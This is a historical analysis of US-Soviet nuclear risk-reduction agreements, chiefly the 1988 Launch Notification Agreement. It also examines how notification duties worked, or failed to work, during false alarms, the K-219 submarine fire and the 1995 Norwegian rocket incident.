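When the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened on 1 April 1988, they had to carry only the launch notices that the 1971 and 1972 agreements required, and many missile tests fell outside both. On 31 May, at the Moscow summit, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze signed the Launch Notification Agreement, which requires notice of every ICBM and SLBM launch, regardless of the missile's direction.

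### The launches that earlier rules missed

Article 4 of the 1971 agreement did not apply to Soviet tests from Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula, because they stayed within Soviet territory. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 did not cover them either, because missiles landing on Kamchatka did not endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas.

Even when the 1972 agreement required a warning before a launch, the warning did not have to mention a missile. An American officer might guess that a large area of the Pacific had been closed for a missile test, but it could also have been closed for gunnery practice.

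Article XVI of the 1979 SALT II treaty would have gone further by requiring each side to announce planned ICBM launches "well in advance", except for single launches that stayed within national territory. A lone Soviet missile bound for Kamchatka would still have been exempt, but not two in flight at once, presumably because several launches together look more like an attack. Pacific Forum describes the clause as covering submarine-launched missiles too, but Article XVI mentions only ICBMs.

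The exemption suited Moscow better than Washington. The United States would have had to announce all its ICBM tests across the Pacific, while the Soviet Union could have left many of its tests unannounced. The clause never took effect, because President Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

In a speech in Berlin in June 1982, President Reagan promised new proposals on launch notices. On 22 November he announced that the United States had proposed advance notice of all test launches of ICBMs, SLBMs and land-based intermediate-range missiles, regardless of direction. This would have ended the exemption for domestic launches and extended the duty to submarine-launched missiles.

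| Text | Launches covered | Main omissions | Notice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Planned launches beyond national territory towards the other side | Tests at home or in other directions | In advance, with no minimum | In force |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Launches that endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas | Flights that stay over land | Public warning, as a rule 3 to 5 days ahead | In force |
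| SALT II, 1979 | ICBMs leaving national territory; two or more ICBMs in flight at once | SLBMs; single ICBMs within national territory | "Well in advance" | Never ratified |
| Reagan's proposal, 1982 | Test launches of ICBMs, SLBMs and land-based intermediate-range missiles | Shorter-range missiles | In advance | Proposal only |
| Launch Notification Agreement, 1988 | All ICBMs and SLBMs | All other missiles; most space rockets | At least 24 hours | In force |

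### Two weeks in May

Reagan's proposal went to the START negotiations, where it stalled. According to Pacific Forum, Moscow refused to consider confidence-building measures separately from a final treaty. After the round ended on 8 December 1983, Moscow also refused to set a date for more talks because of the dispute over American intermediate-range missiles in Europe.

The talks resumed in 1985, and both sides wrote similar launch notification clauses into the joint draft of the START treaty. By the spring of 1988 they had nearly agreed on those clauses but still disagreed on much of the rest of the treaty. When the foreign ministers met in Geneva in mid-May, the United States proposed signing the launch clause as a separate agreement. The American START negotiator then gave his Soviet counterpart a draft. On 29 May, the day the summit opened, the Soviet side accepted the idea and offered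 a very similar draft of its own, according to the Reagan Library. The ministers signed the agreement on 31 May.

Moscow had therefore dropped its earlier objection to a separate agreement. The summit probably helped, since START was not ready and both leaders would have wanted something to sign. The INF Treaty, which took effect on 1 June 1988, would also eliminate the missiles at the centre of the 1983 dispute, so there was less reason to include them in the new agreement.

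Separating the clause from START proved important, because the two governments did not sign that treaty until July 1991, and it was in force only from December 1994 to December 2009. A launch rule that existed only in START would have begun more than six years later, and the two sides would have had to replace it when the treaty expired. While in force, START also required each side to name the type of missile, announce launches of ICBMs and SLBMs used to carry objects into the upper atmosphere or space, and give the other side access to telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits or records in flight.

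### What the 1988 text requires

The first of the agreement's six short articles requires notice of "any launch" of an ICBM or SLBM, so the duty is not limited to tests and also covers flights that stay within the launching country's territory. The text does not define an ICBM, but SALT II had already set the threshold at a range of more than 5,500 kilometres.

A notice must reach the other side through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at least 24 hours ahead. It gives three facts:

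- the planned date of the launch
- the area from which the missile will take off
- the area where its re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads or dummies, will come down.

The rules for the launch area are looser for submarines, which depend on hiding. The notice may name a sea or bay, or only one quarter of an ocean. A quarter of the Pacific is about 40 million square kilometres, roughly four times the size of the United States, so the notice reveals almost nothing about the submarine's position.

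The notifying side must give geographic coordinates for the impact area, either for the corners of a zone or for the centre of a circle with a stated radius. It also decides how large the area is. In theory it could choose one so large that the notice was useless, though that would be hard to reconcile with carrying out the agreement in good faith.

The notice does not have to state the hour of the launch, its purpose or the type of missile. The two governments promise to consult on how the agreement is working, but only "as mutually agreed", the same weak wording as in 1971. The agreement has no end date, and under Article VI either side may leave after 12 months' written notice.

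### From decision to detection

Suppose that in autumn 1988 Soviet commanders decide to fire one missile from Kazakhstan to Kamchatka on 10 October. They choose the launch site and target zone, as they would for any test. At least 24 hours before the launch, the Moscow centre faxes the date, the launch area and the target zone's coordinates to Washington. The watch officer at the State Department translates the notice and alerts the military commands that watch for missiles.

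Bad weather then delays the launch until 12 October. Moscow does not have to report the delay, because a notice stays valid for four days, counting from the launch date it gives. A launch on 15 October would need a new notice. Moscow would not have to report a cancellation either.

On 12 October an American satellite detects the heat of the missile's engines soon after it leaves the ground. The launch point and date match the notice, so the officers on duty have an innocent explanation in the first minutes, before they can tell where the missile is going. As it climbs, they can calculate where it will land and compare that with the coordinates from Moscow.

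If Moscow had sent no notice, Washington would have a satellite record of a launch and no matching fax. Soviet officials could not reply that the flight was domestic or that they had judged the risk small, because the agreement allows neither excuse. They might claim that the missile was not an ICBM, but American radar would have measured how far it flew. Washington could prove just as easily that a notice was late, since staff at its centre would know when it arrived.

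Washington could probably detect missile launches more easily than Moscow could. Soviet warning satellites of the 1980s mainly watched the American missile fields, so they might have missed an unannounced submarine launch in a distant ocean. But the US Navy could not count on a launch going undetected, and it had little to gain from hiding a routine test.

A government planning a surprise attack might announce a test as cover, since a notice cannot prove that a missile is unarmed. But one announced test would not explain dozens of missiles, and any missile headed for an American city would soon leave the path to the announced impact area.

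### Why the trigger is cleaner than those of 1971

The duties in Articles 2 and 3 of the 1971 agreement apply to unexpected events, and the officials who must judge how dangerous such an event is may be frightened or embarrassed. A missile test, by contrast, is planned, and the government that must give notice also chooses the date, so requiring 24 hours' notice is reasonable.

Launches are also easy to count. Each one either had a notice or did not, so after a year the two governments could compare lists. They could not do this for incidents under the 1971 agreement, because each side judges those for itself.

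A government also gives up very little by announcing a launch. The other side will probably see it anyway, and the launching country usually has to warn ships and aircraft away from the impact area. Reporting a nuclear accident, by contrast, exposes a failure that might otherwise stay secret.

But the agreement works best for routine, deliberate launches, which are the least likely to mean that something has gone wrong. No one can give advance notice of a missile fired by accident or without orders, so the vaguer duties of 1971 still have to cover it.

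The 1988 agreement does not cover cruise missiles or shorter-range ballistic missiles, and it binds only two countries. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine. American compliance could not have prevented that alarm, because the agreement did not cover Norwegian launches.

### A voluntary version

The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary political understanding, offers a rough comparison with a binding duty to announce launches. Since 2002 it has asked subscribing states, of which there are now 145, to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. It sets no clear deadline and does not firmly define which missiles count, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026).

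Russia began sending notices under the code in 2004 and stopped in 2008. It complained that the United States and others were not doing the same, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. The United States had held back while it waited for a broader notification scheme with Russia. That scheme never came into operation, and the United States began sending notices under the code only in June 2010. Pacific Forum reports no disruption to notices under the 1988 agreement in those years or any others.

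The legal difference may explain some of this, because Russia would have breached the 1988 agreement by stopping its notices without a year's warning. But reciprocity could explain it equally well. Under the 1988 agreement, Russia received notice of each American launch, while under the code it was giving the United States information and getting none back.

### Launch notices after New START

On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. But the Russian Foreign Ministry said the same day that Russia would keep exchanging launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

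Five weeks later, on 29 March 2023, Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Russia had stopped all notifications, and news agencies took this to include missile tests. The next day he said that launch notices would continue. He had apparently meant the many reports that New START required on the location and status of weapons. In October 2023 the Foreign Ministry repeated that Russia was still sending launch notices to Washington, according to the Russian news agency TASS.

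Russia notified the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on 21 November 2024. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, said the next day that Russia had sent the warning 30 minutes before the launch, though it was not obliged to because the missile was of intermediate range. The 1988 agreement, had it applied, would have required much earlier notice. The warning suggests that Moscow saw some value in notification even when the agreement did not require it, since a large missile rising from Russia could have alarmed American officers whatever its legal category.

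In April 2025 the State Department wrote that the 1988 agreement and the 1989 agreement on bomber exercises "remain in force independent of New START". New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and six months after it expired the two governments had no dialogue on the subject.

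Launch notices seem to have continued. On 11 August 2026, after a Chinese submarine launch in July, the United States and forty other countries issued a joint statement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. They asked governments to announce ICBM, SLBM and space launches "no less than 24 hours in advance", according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026). The 1988 agreement set the same minimum. The Russian Foreign Ministry called the demand legally unfounded but said it was not aimed at Russia, which already sends such notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis. The state broadcaster RT reported the ministry's statement on 22 August in *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

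Neither government publishes its notices, so outsiders cannot check them against a list of launches. Russia's word, weak evidence on its own, is more credible because Washington can see Russian launches and would have good reason to complain about a missing notice. In May 2026, Pacific Forum took the absence of accusations from either side as a sign that both were still complying.

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Putin, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

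## Did the duties to notify work when the events occurred?

Both governments have routinely announced planned missile launches. Their record is much weaker on the unplanned events covered by the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. The published documents show one prompt notice of a nuclear accident, which Moscow gave in 1986 after a fire on a missile submarine near Bermuda. The documents contain no sign that either government told the other about its own false missile warnings, although both had several.

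| Event | Duty that may have applied | Did the other side get notice? | Timing and route |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1973 Middle East crisis | 1973 agreement: urgent consultation | Moscow wrote to Washington; Washington did not announce its nuclear alert | Same night, through the Soviet ambassador |
| US false warning, 9 November 1979 | 1971 agreement, Articles 3 and 5 | No sign of it; Moscow complained after press reports | US reply after 25 days, through diplomats |
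| US false warnings, 3 and 6 June 1980 | Articles 3 and 5 | No sign of it; Soviet officials asked | US answer by 16 June, at a meeting |
| Soviet false warning, 26 September 1983 | Article 3 | No public record of any | None known |
| Fire on the Soviet submarine K-219, 3 October 1986 | Article 2 or 5 | Yes | Probably the next day, in a message from Gorbachev |
| Norwegian research rocket, 25 January 1995 | None of the five agreements | Yes, but the radar crews did not get it | Weeks ahead, through the Norwegian foreign ministry |

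### Six secret codes

By the time of the false warnings, the two governments had made the 1971 duties easier to carry out. On 30 September 1976 they signed a protocol in Geneva that let them send urgent notices over the Hotline as short codes. It took effect in March 1977 and may have stayed entirely secret until the Carter Library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

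The U.S. Department of Defense attached the protocol to its 1977 paper on the Hotline. An operator would send the word ATOM and a number, and the other side would look up the corresponding message in text it already held. ATOM 111 meant an accident with a possible nuclear detonation, ATOM 222 meant unidentified objects on a warning system, and ATOM 333 meant interference with such a system. Two other codes were for unexplained nuclear incidents. A government would send ATOM 555 to ask the other for an explanation, and ATOM 666 to try to keep the other from misreading its own actions.

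The protocol also partly filled two gaps in the 1971 agreement. A government that received an ATOM 222, 333 or 555 message now had to reply urgently with any appropriate information it had. ATOM 444 covered an unarmed missile that went astray after a failed launch, but the launching government still decided whether the other side might misread the flight and whether to send a notice.

None of these codes appears in the published records of the incidents below. The codes reduced the time needed to transmit a message but not the time needed to decide to send it, because the president still had to approve every outgoing American message, either directly or through one of three senior officials.

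### American false warnings, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet missile attack got into the live warning displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. The simulated attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and ICBMs. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. All commands identified the data as false in under six minutes, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979).

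Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, came within a minute of calling President Carter about a reported attack by 2,200 missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) links this to the November alarm, but the Arms Control Association dates it to June 1980.

Article 3 probably did not apply on 9 November, because the satellites and radars had detected no "unidentified objects" and the screens showed an attack labelled as Soviet. An alarm five weeks earlier fits the article better. On 3 October a warning system reported a submarine missile launch off Oregon, and Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Even a short Hotline message took about five minutes to send, so Moscow would have received a notice at about the time the missile was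 due to land.

Article 5, on keeping one's actions from being misread, is more relevant to the November false warning, if a false warning counts as an "unexplained nuclear incident". Washington had sent up fighters and a command plane for no reason Moscow could see, and could have explained this within hours. The released documents do not show that anyone considered doing so.

Soviet leaders may have detected the alert themselves, but their complaint cited only "reports". Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin delivered the complaint, a message from Leonid Brezhnev to Carter, on 13 November, and Secretary of State Vance forwarded the text the same day (Vance 1979). Brezhnev wrote that there should be no such errors, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was also alarmed that, according to the reports, nobody had told Carter or the secretary of defense. He did not mention the 1971 agreement.

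American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's concern was sincere. NATO was to decide in December whether to base new American missiles in Europe, and the Soviet news agency TASS soon made the same argument as Brezhnev. In *Memorandum From the Military Assistant to the President's Assistant*, Odom called the message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Washington would have worried too if a Soviet false alert had sent up a dozen planes. In a memorandum released by the US State Department (1979), he wrote that false alerts were not rare and that officials' "complacency" disturbed him. He wanted a plain reply calling the Soviet concern understandable.

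Washington chose the sharper version of its reply, which called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". A mid-level official gave it to a Soviet embassy counsellor on 4 December. The Soviet embassy answered on 19 December that Moscow had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern". The State Department had sent its mission to NATO a briefing for the allies on 28 November, but even that briefing left out the command plane, though it mentioned the fighters.

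On 3 June 1980 a faulty NORAD computer showed first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Bomber crews started their engines. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after officers had found the warning to be false, and it stayed up for several hours. The fault returned on 6 June. Some bomber crews again started their engines, but the president's command plane did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although NORAD could not make it fail again in later tests.

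This time Soviet officials asked about the alerts, as Article 5 allows. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko raised them with the American ambassador in Moscow, and on 16 June Dobrynin asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about them. Muskie replied that the false signals created no danger of war because people would judge them before anyone acted.

Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official said only, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". A notice to Moscow might have reduced that risk, at least once the Americans knew the warning was false.

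### Soviet false warnings

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported several missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because the visual picture did not confirm it and he reasoned that a real American attack would involve more than a few missiles. An investigation later found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting. This account comes from Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025).

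Article 3 fits this case fairly well. If Moscow had sent ATOM 222, Washington would have had to answer urgently, and it could have replied that it had launched nothing. A Soviet officer who feared an attack might not have believed the reply. But no public record of such a message exists, and Washington learned of the alarm only years later, so Moscow almost certainly did not send one.

This does not prove a breach. Podvig describes Soviet documents on such accidents as "virtually nonexistent", and historians rely mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Historians cannot tell whether anyone in Moscow considered the 1971 agreement that night or decided that the qualifier excused them from notifying.

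Soviet officials could have defended staying silent by arguing that the alarm created little risk of war. Podvig thinks later accounts exaggerate the danger, because Soviet procedure did not call for a launch on a warning alone. At most, the leadership would probably have issued a preliminary command, which connected the channels for a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. But either government could use confidence in its own safeguards to excuse silence about almost any false alarm.

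The Soviet Union had also had accidents much like the American one of November 1979. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran its computer in training mode for a visiting party official without telling headquarters. The General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China, and the early-warning army's command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the system treated an American missile trajectory, which was used for calibration, as real. In November 1979 Brezhnev told Carter that such errors must never happen, though he may not have known about the Soviet ones.

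Moscow probably had no duty to report the first of these, because Article 3 covers only a risk of war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second is closer to the article's subject, but like the American test data, it involved no real object in the sky.

### The fire on K-219

On 3 October 1986, leaking missile fuel caused an explosion several hundred miles from Bermuda on K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying about 30 nuclear warheads. The crew shut down the reactors and tried to save the boat, but it sank while being towed on 6 October.

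Gorbachev told Reagan about the fire two hours before TASS reported it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986). He assured Reagan there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental launch or radioactive contamination. The National Security Archive (2016) dates this notice to 3 October, but Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1986) records it on 4 October. The diary is probably the better evidence, so Moscow seems to have waited until the day after the explosion. This was slow, given the duty to notify "immediately", but much quicker than Washington's explanation in 1979.

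Article 2 of the 1971 agreement would have applied if the accident involved a possible detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Gorbachev's message denied any danger of a detonation, so by Moscow's account the duty to notify may not have arisen. If it did not, the best-documented case of prompt notice was voluntary. It is unclear from the published accounts which channel Moscow used or whether it invoked the agreement.

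The Soviet leaders seem to have had political motives. Moscow's attempt to conceal the Chernobyl reactor disaster in April had badly damaged its reputation, and the Reykjavik summit was a week away. Reagan wrote in his diary, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect".

The minutes of the Politburo of the CC CPSU (1986), the Soviet leadership's top committee, support Reagan's guess that Moscow had learned from its mistake. At the meeting on 6 October, Gorbachev reported that Reagan had thanked Moscow for the quick notice and that the Americans had offered help. He proposed informing Washington, the International Atomic Energy Agency and TASS again now that the boat had sunk. Nobody mentioned a legal duty. The leaders also feared that the Americans would raise the wreck, and Gorbachev wanted to discourage this by saying that Moscow was preparing further measures of its own.

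The Soviets gave notice promptly but were not entirely frank. Admiral Vladimir Chernavin, the navy's commander, told the Politburo that corrosion would eventually release radioactivity at great depth, but that it would not reach the surface. Gorbachev first suggested admitting this possibility, but in the end told his colleagues to announce that there was no threat of contamination.

### Norway's warning in 1995

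The alarm over a Norwegian research rocket is a useful example of a notice that was sent but did not reach the right people in the Russian government. None of the five agreements covered the launch, and Norway gave the notice voluntarily.

According to the Nuclear Museum, the scientists asked the Norwegian foreign ministry on 21 December 1994 to warn neighbouring countries of launches between 15 January and 10 February 1995. On 25 January they fired a Black Brant XII, which was much larger than their earlier rockets and about the size of an American submarine-launched missile. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and the warning system raised an alarm.

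Accounts differ on where the notice got lost. The Nuclear Museum reports that it never reached Russian officials. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says Russia received it but did not pass it on to the radar technicians. Podvig also thinks the radar operators probably never received it.

Even if they had, the notice might not have reassured them completely. It gave a launch window of 27 days, so an officer reading it could not have known which morning to expect a rocket. A notice under the 1988 agreement would have covered only four days.

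How dangerous the incident was is also disputed. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". President Boris Yeltsin claimed the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to speak with military leaders. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that aides demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin only after the incident.

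Norway changed its notification procedures after the 1995 launch. In January 1999 Russian sensors detected another Norwegian research rocket, and a spokesman for the missile forces calmly announced that it posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time* (1999). The better procedures probably helped, but by then Russian officers would have been watching for Norwegian rockets anyway.

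### The duty to consult in October 1973

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on 22 June 1973. If relations between the two countries, between either of them and another country, or between other countries "appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict", Article IV requires the two governments to consult urgently and make every effort to avert the risk. This duty covers far more situations than the 1971 agreement does, but it does not require either government to disclose any particular fact.

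Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. Soviet leaders had a few days' warning and did not consult Washington, though they could argue that a regional war did not yet involve a nuclear risk. The two governments consulted a good deal during the war. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, flew to Moscow on 20 October, and the two sides agreed on ceasefire terms.

The ceasefire broke down. On 24 October Brezhnev wrote to Nixon proposing that the two countries enforce it together, and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. Dobrynin read the letter to Kissinger over the telephone. Nixon was reportedly indisposed, so Kissinger met with other senior officials, and they raised American forces to DEFCON 3, according to Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon*.

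Washington did not tell Moscow about the alert. American officials expected Soviet intelligence to notice it and wanted it to serve as a warning. In a reply sent in Nixon's name the next morning, they cited the 1973 agreement as a reason for Moscow not to send troops, but did not mention the alert. When Washington went to the same alert level in 2001, it chose to explain the alert to Moscow.

It is hard to say whether either side breached Article IV, because Brezhnev's letter was a form of consultation as well as a threat, and the article does not forbid an alert. Historians disagree about his intentions. An article summarised by Russia Matters attributes Soviet conduct to bad crisis management, while Mosaic's *Newly Translated Documents Reveal the Extent of the Soviet Union's Escalation* (2018) reports that Brezhnev was trying to exploit Nixon's weakness during the Watergate scandal. The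 crisis eased on 25 October, when the UN Security Council agreed to send a peacekeeping force without American or Soviet troops.

### Why governments stay silent

Moscow had less to lose by reporting K-219 because Washington was likely to find out anyway. American forces were watching as Soviet ships evacuated the crew. Moscow had a much better chance of keeping secret an accident at a Soviet port in Kamchatka in September 1977. A crew loading a nuclear-armed missile onto a submarine damaged the missile's fuel tanks. The missile caught fire and exploded, and its warhead landed undamaged in the water. The ATOM codes had been in force for six months, but Podvig's account mentions no notice to Washington.

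The duties were also lopsided in practice because only the United States had a free press. American newspapers reported the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within days, so Moscow could complain about them. Soviet newspapers did not report Soviet false alarms, so Washington did not know about them and could not complain that it had not been notified. The threat of retaliation in kind, which may help ensure that each side gives notice of launches, therefore did little to encourage notices of false alarms.

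The qualifier also creates a timing problem. A false alarm is most dangerous in its first minutes, when officers do not know whether it is real and have no time to draft or approve a message. By the time they can send one, they usually know the alarm was false, and their government can decide that it no longer creates a risk of war and need not be reported. A duty to explain any false alarm that had set forces moving, even after it was over, would have avoided this problem, but none of the five agreements contains one.

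How risky it is to admit a failure depends on politics at the time. In November 1979 an American apology could have helped Moscow's campaign against the new missiles in Europe. In September 1983 the Soviet Union had just shot down a Korean airliner, and disclosing the false alarm would have meant admitting that its new warning satellites were unreliable. In October 1986 silence was riskier than disclosure, because another cover-up so soon after Chernobyl could have spoiled the Reykjavik summit.

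A notice can also fail because the information doesn't reach the people who need it. In 1979 Shulman found that American procedures did not include telling the secretary of state about an all-out attack, so the country's chief diplomat might not have known there was anything to explain. Norway's notice in 1995 had the opposite problem. It reached diplomats but not the radar crews, because the routine step of passing it on from the foreign ministry was missed. Chatham House notes that this misunderstanding arose even though relations were friendly.

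## Why did these understandings become signed obligations?

Both governments often kept quiet about their own accidents and false alarms, yet they signed five agreements meant to improve communication. In most cases, at least one of them had been interested in such an agreement for years. They usually signed once they had dropped the parts that favoured one side and stopped tying the rest to a larger deal. A scare or an approaching summit sometimes added urgency.

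### Seven possible explanations

| Possible cause | Hotline, 1963 | Accidents Measures, 1971 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Launch Notification, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent scare | Yes: Cuba | No single one | Years of collisions | Partly: events of 1983 | No |
| Narrow technical subject | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No limits on forces | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
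| Summit that needed something to sign | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Officials already in regular contact | Partly: Geneva committee | Yes: SALT | No | Partly: Hotline talks | Yes: START |
| Domestic sponsors | Partly: Schelling and Gorkin | None obvious | Yes: both navies | Yes: Nunn and Warner | Partly: Reagan |
| Earlier text to build on | Proposals only | Hotline memorandum | Rules of the road | 1971 and 1972 agreements; Hotline upgrade | 1971 agreement; START draft |

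The Hotline is the clearest case of a scare leading to an agreement. Miller points out that the idea was old but became appealing and feasible only after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

At sea, the fear built up over years, according to a book review from the Naval Historical Foundation (2018). In *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, Redden and Saunders (2012) explain that the danger seemed to grow because ships met in large groups all over the world, so one collision could draw in other ships before either capital could stop it. The air incidents of the 1940s and 1950s, they write, had usually involved a few planes in known places, with ground controllers directing the pilots. Dangerous encounters at sea fell from late 1968 through 1969, then rose again in 1970, beginning with Okean 70, a Soviet exercise with more than 200 vessels. Moscow accepted the American offer of talks that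 November.

Redden and Saunders identify two other causes of the naval agreement. Soviet spy ships and aircraft had begun to operate near the United States and its fleets, where they were as exposed to harassment as American ones were near the Soviet Union. Political relations between the two countries were also improving. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation probably mattered most, but that the evidence is too limited to weigh the three causes precisely.

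Neither a scare nor a summit was essential. No scare prompted the Launch Notification Agreement, and the governments signed the first two agreements without a summit. Summits do seem to have sped up the other negotiations, most obviously in 1988, when the two sides turned a draft treaty clause into a separate agreement in about two weeks. Leaders planning a summit want it to succeed. In April 1972, for example, Brezhnev told Kissinger that both sides wanted the Moscow meeting to end well, according to a record published by the U.S. Department of State.

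Domestic sponsors mattered most for the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The Pentagon had advised against a centre in 1983, and the idea might have been dropped if Nunn and Warner had not kept pressing for it.

All five agreements covered a narrow subject and set no limits on forces, so the table cannot show whether either feature made a difference. Testing that requires comparing them with understandings that never became signed obligations.

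### What the negotiators left out

*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) compares successful and failed attempts at nuclear cooperation. One failure was Open Skies, President Eisenhower's July 1955 proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft fly over their territory, so that each could see that the other was not preparing for war. Moscow rejected it two weeks later. The Soviet Union was far more secretive than the United States, so Soviet leaders had reason to think they would give away more than they learned. Like the risk-reduction agreements that were later signed, Open Skies would not have limited any weapons, so the absence of weapons limits was not enough to make a proposal succeed.

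McDonnell concludes that such cooperation is more likely when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, leaders take a long view and cheating is hard to hide. The first condition fits the five agreements well. The evidence is in the proposals that the negotiators dropped:

- Moscow's 1963 ban on strategic weapons on foreign territory, which would have cost the United States far more
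- joint action against provocative attacks, which Washington saw as a near-alliance against China
- fixed distances at sea, which would have hindered American spying more than Soviet spying
- the SALT II exemption for domestic missile tests, which favoured Moscow.

These dropped proposals are better evidence than the features all five agreements share, because each can be compared with terms that the same negotiators accepted in the same talks, under the same political conditions.

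The condition about cheating fits less well. Missile launches are hard to hide, but the two governments promised in 1971 to report some false alarms, which are easy to hide. They may have been willing to promise this because they gave up little by doing so. Each kept the right to judge which events were dangerous enough to report, and neither would be worse off than before if the other stayed silent.

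McDonnell also advises governments to keep nuclear cooperation separate from their other disputes. The Johnson administration negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty with Moscow while it had as many as 500,000 Americans fighting communist forces in Vietnam. The two governments likewise separated the Hotline from their disarmament plans, signed the accident measures before the missile treaties, and took launch notices out of START.

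The launch clause suggests that separation mattered. One version was lost with SALT II, and Reagan's 1982 proposal stalled while Moscow insisted on a final treaty first. *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (Fisher, 1998) cites the political scientist Richard Haass, who lists a mutually acceptable process among four conditions that make a dispute "ripe" for settlement. The two sides agreed on most of the substance of launch notices years before they agreed on a process. Still, separation may have been a result of agreement and not a cause, since governments can most easily separate the points they have already settled.

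These comparisons still cannot establish how much each cause mattered. There are only five agreements, and they are not independent, because later negotiators reused earlier channels and equipment, and John Warner worked towards both the naval agreement and the centres. The evidence is also much weaker on Soviet motives than on American ones.

### Did the earlier understandings matter?

Only one of the agreements, on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, clearly followed a political understanding. The others grew out of conference proposals, naval protests and professional talks, or larger arms negotiations.

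The 1985 Geneva statement probably helped bring about the agreement that followed. Sceptical officials could still delay the expert talks, but they would be holding up something their own leader had publicly endorsed. The statement alone was not enough, and the leaders had to intervene again at Reykjavik to start formal negotiations.

The provisional text that Warner brought back from Moscow in October 1971 also had some effect, because it settled much of the substance of the naval agreement before Washington decided what legal form to give it.

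In the other three cases, the understanding mostly recorded an agreement that was already likely. After Tsarapkin accepted the Hotline in April 1963, the two delegations settled the circuits, machines and costs in only eleven weeks. The early SALT discussions revealed a shared worry about accidents, but the White House decision in August 1971 not to wait for the other SALT agreements probably did more to get an agreement signed. By the spring of 1988, the launch clause in the START draft was nearly complete.

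The two governments had practical reasons to prefer signed obligations. Each had to spend money on equipment that would be useless if the other stopped maintaining its end of the line. They also needed exact shared rules on codes, signals and the content of notices, which they would have had to write down even without a binding agreement. Making those rules binding was little extra trouble for the American president because none of the agreements needed a Senate vote.

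The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961 remained an informal understanding. In March 1958 Moscow announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The arrangement became firm seven months later and lasted nearly three years, while the governments tried to negotiate a treaty. According to McDonnell, doubts about verification, pressure at home to resume testing and each side's wish to win over world opinion hampered the talks. Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.

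A signed moratorium might have collapsed too, since the pressures to test would have been the same. But it could at least have required notice before either side resumed. The 1963 test ban treaty, which McDonnell thinks reflected lessons from the moratorium, left out underground tests, the hardest kind to verify.

### The Basic Principles of 1972

On 29 May 1972, four days after Warner and Gorshkov signed the naval agreement in Moscow, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a much broader text there, the twelve-point *Basic Principles of Relations* (1972, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database). The two countries promised to "do their utmost to avoid military confrontations" and always to exercise restraint. They also recognised that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense was inconsistent with these aims.

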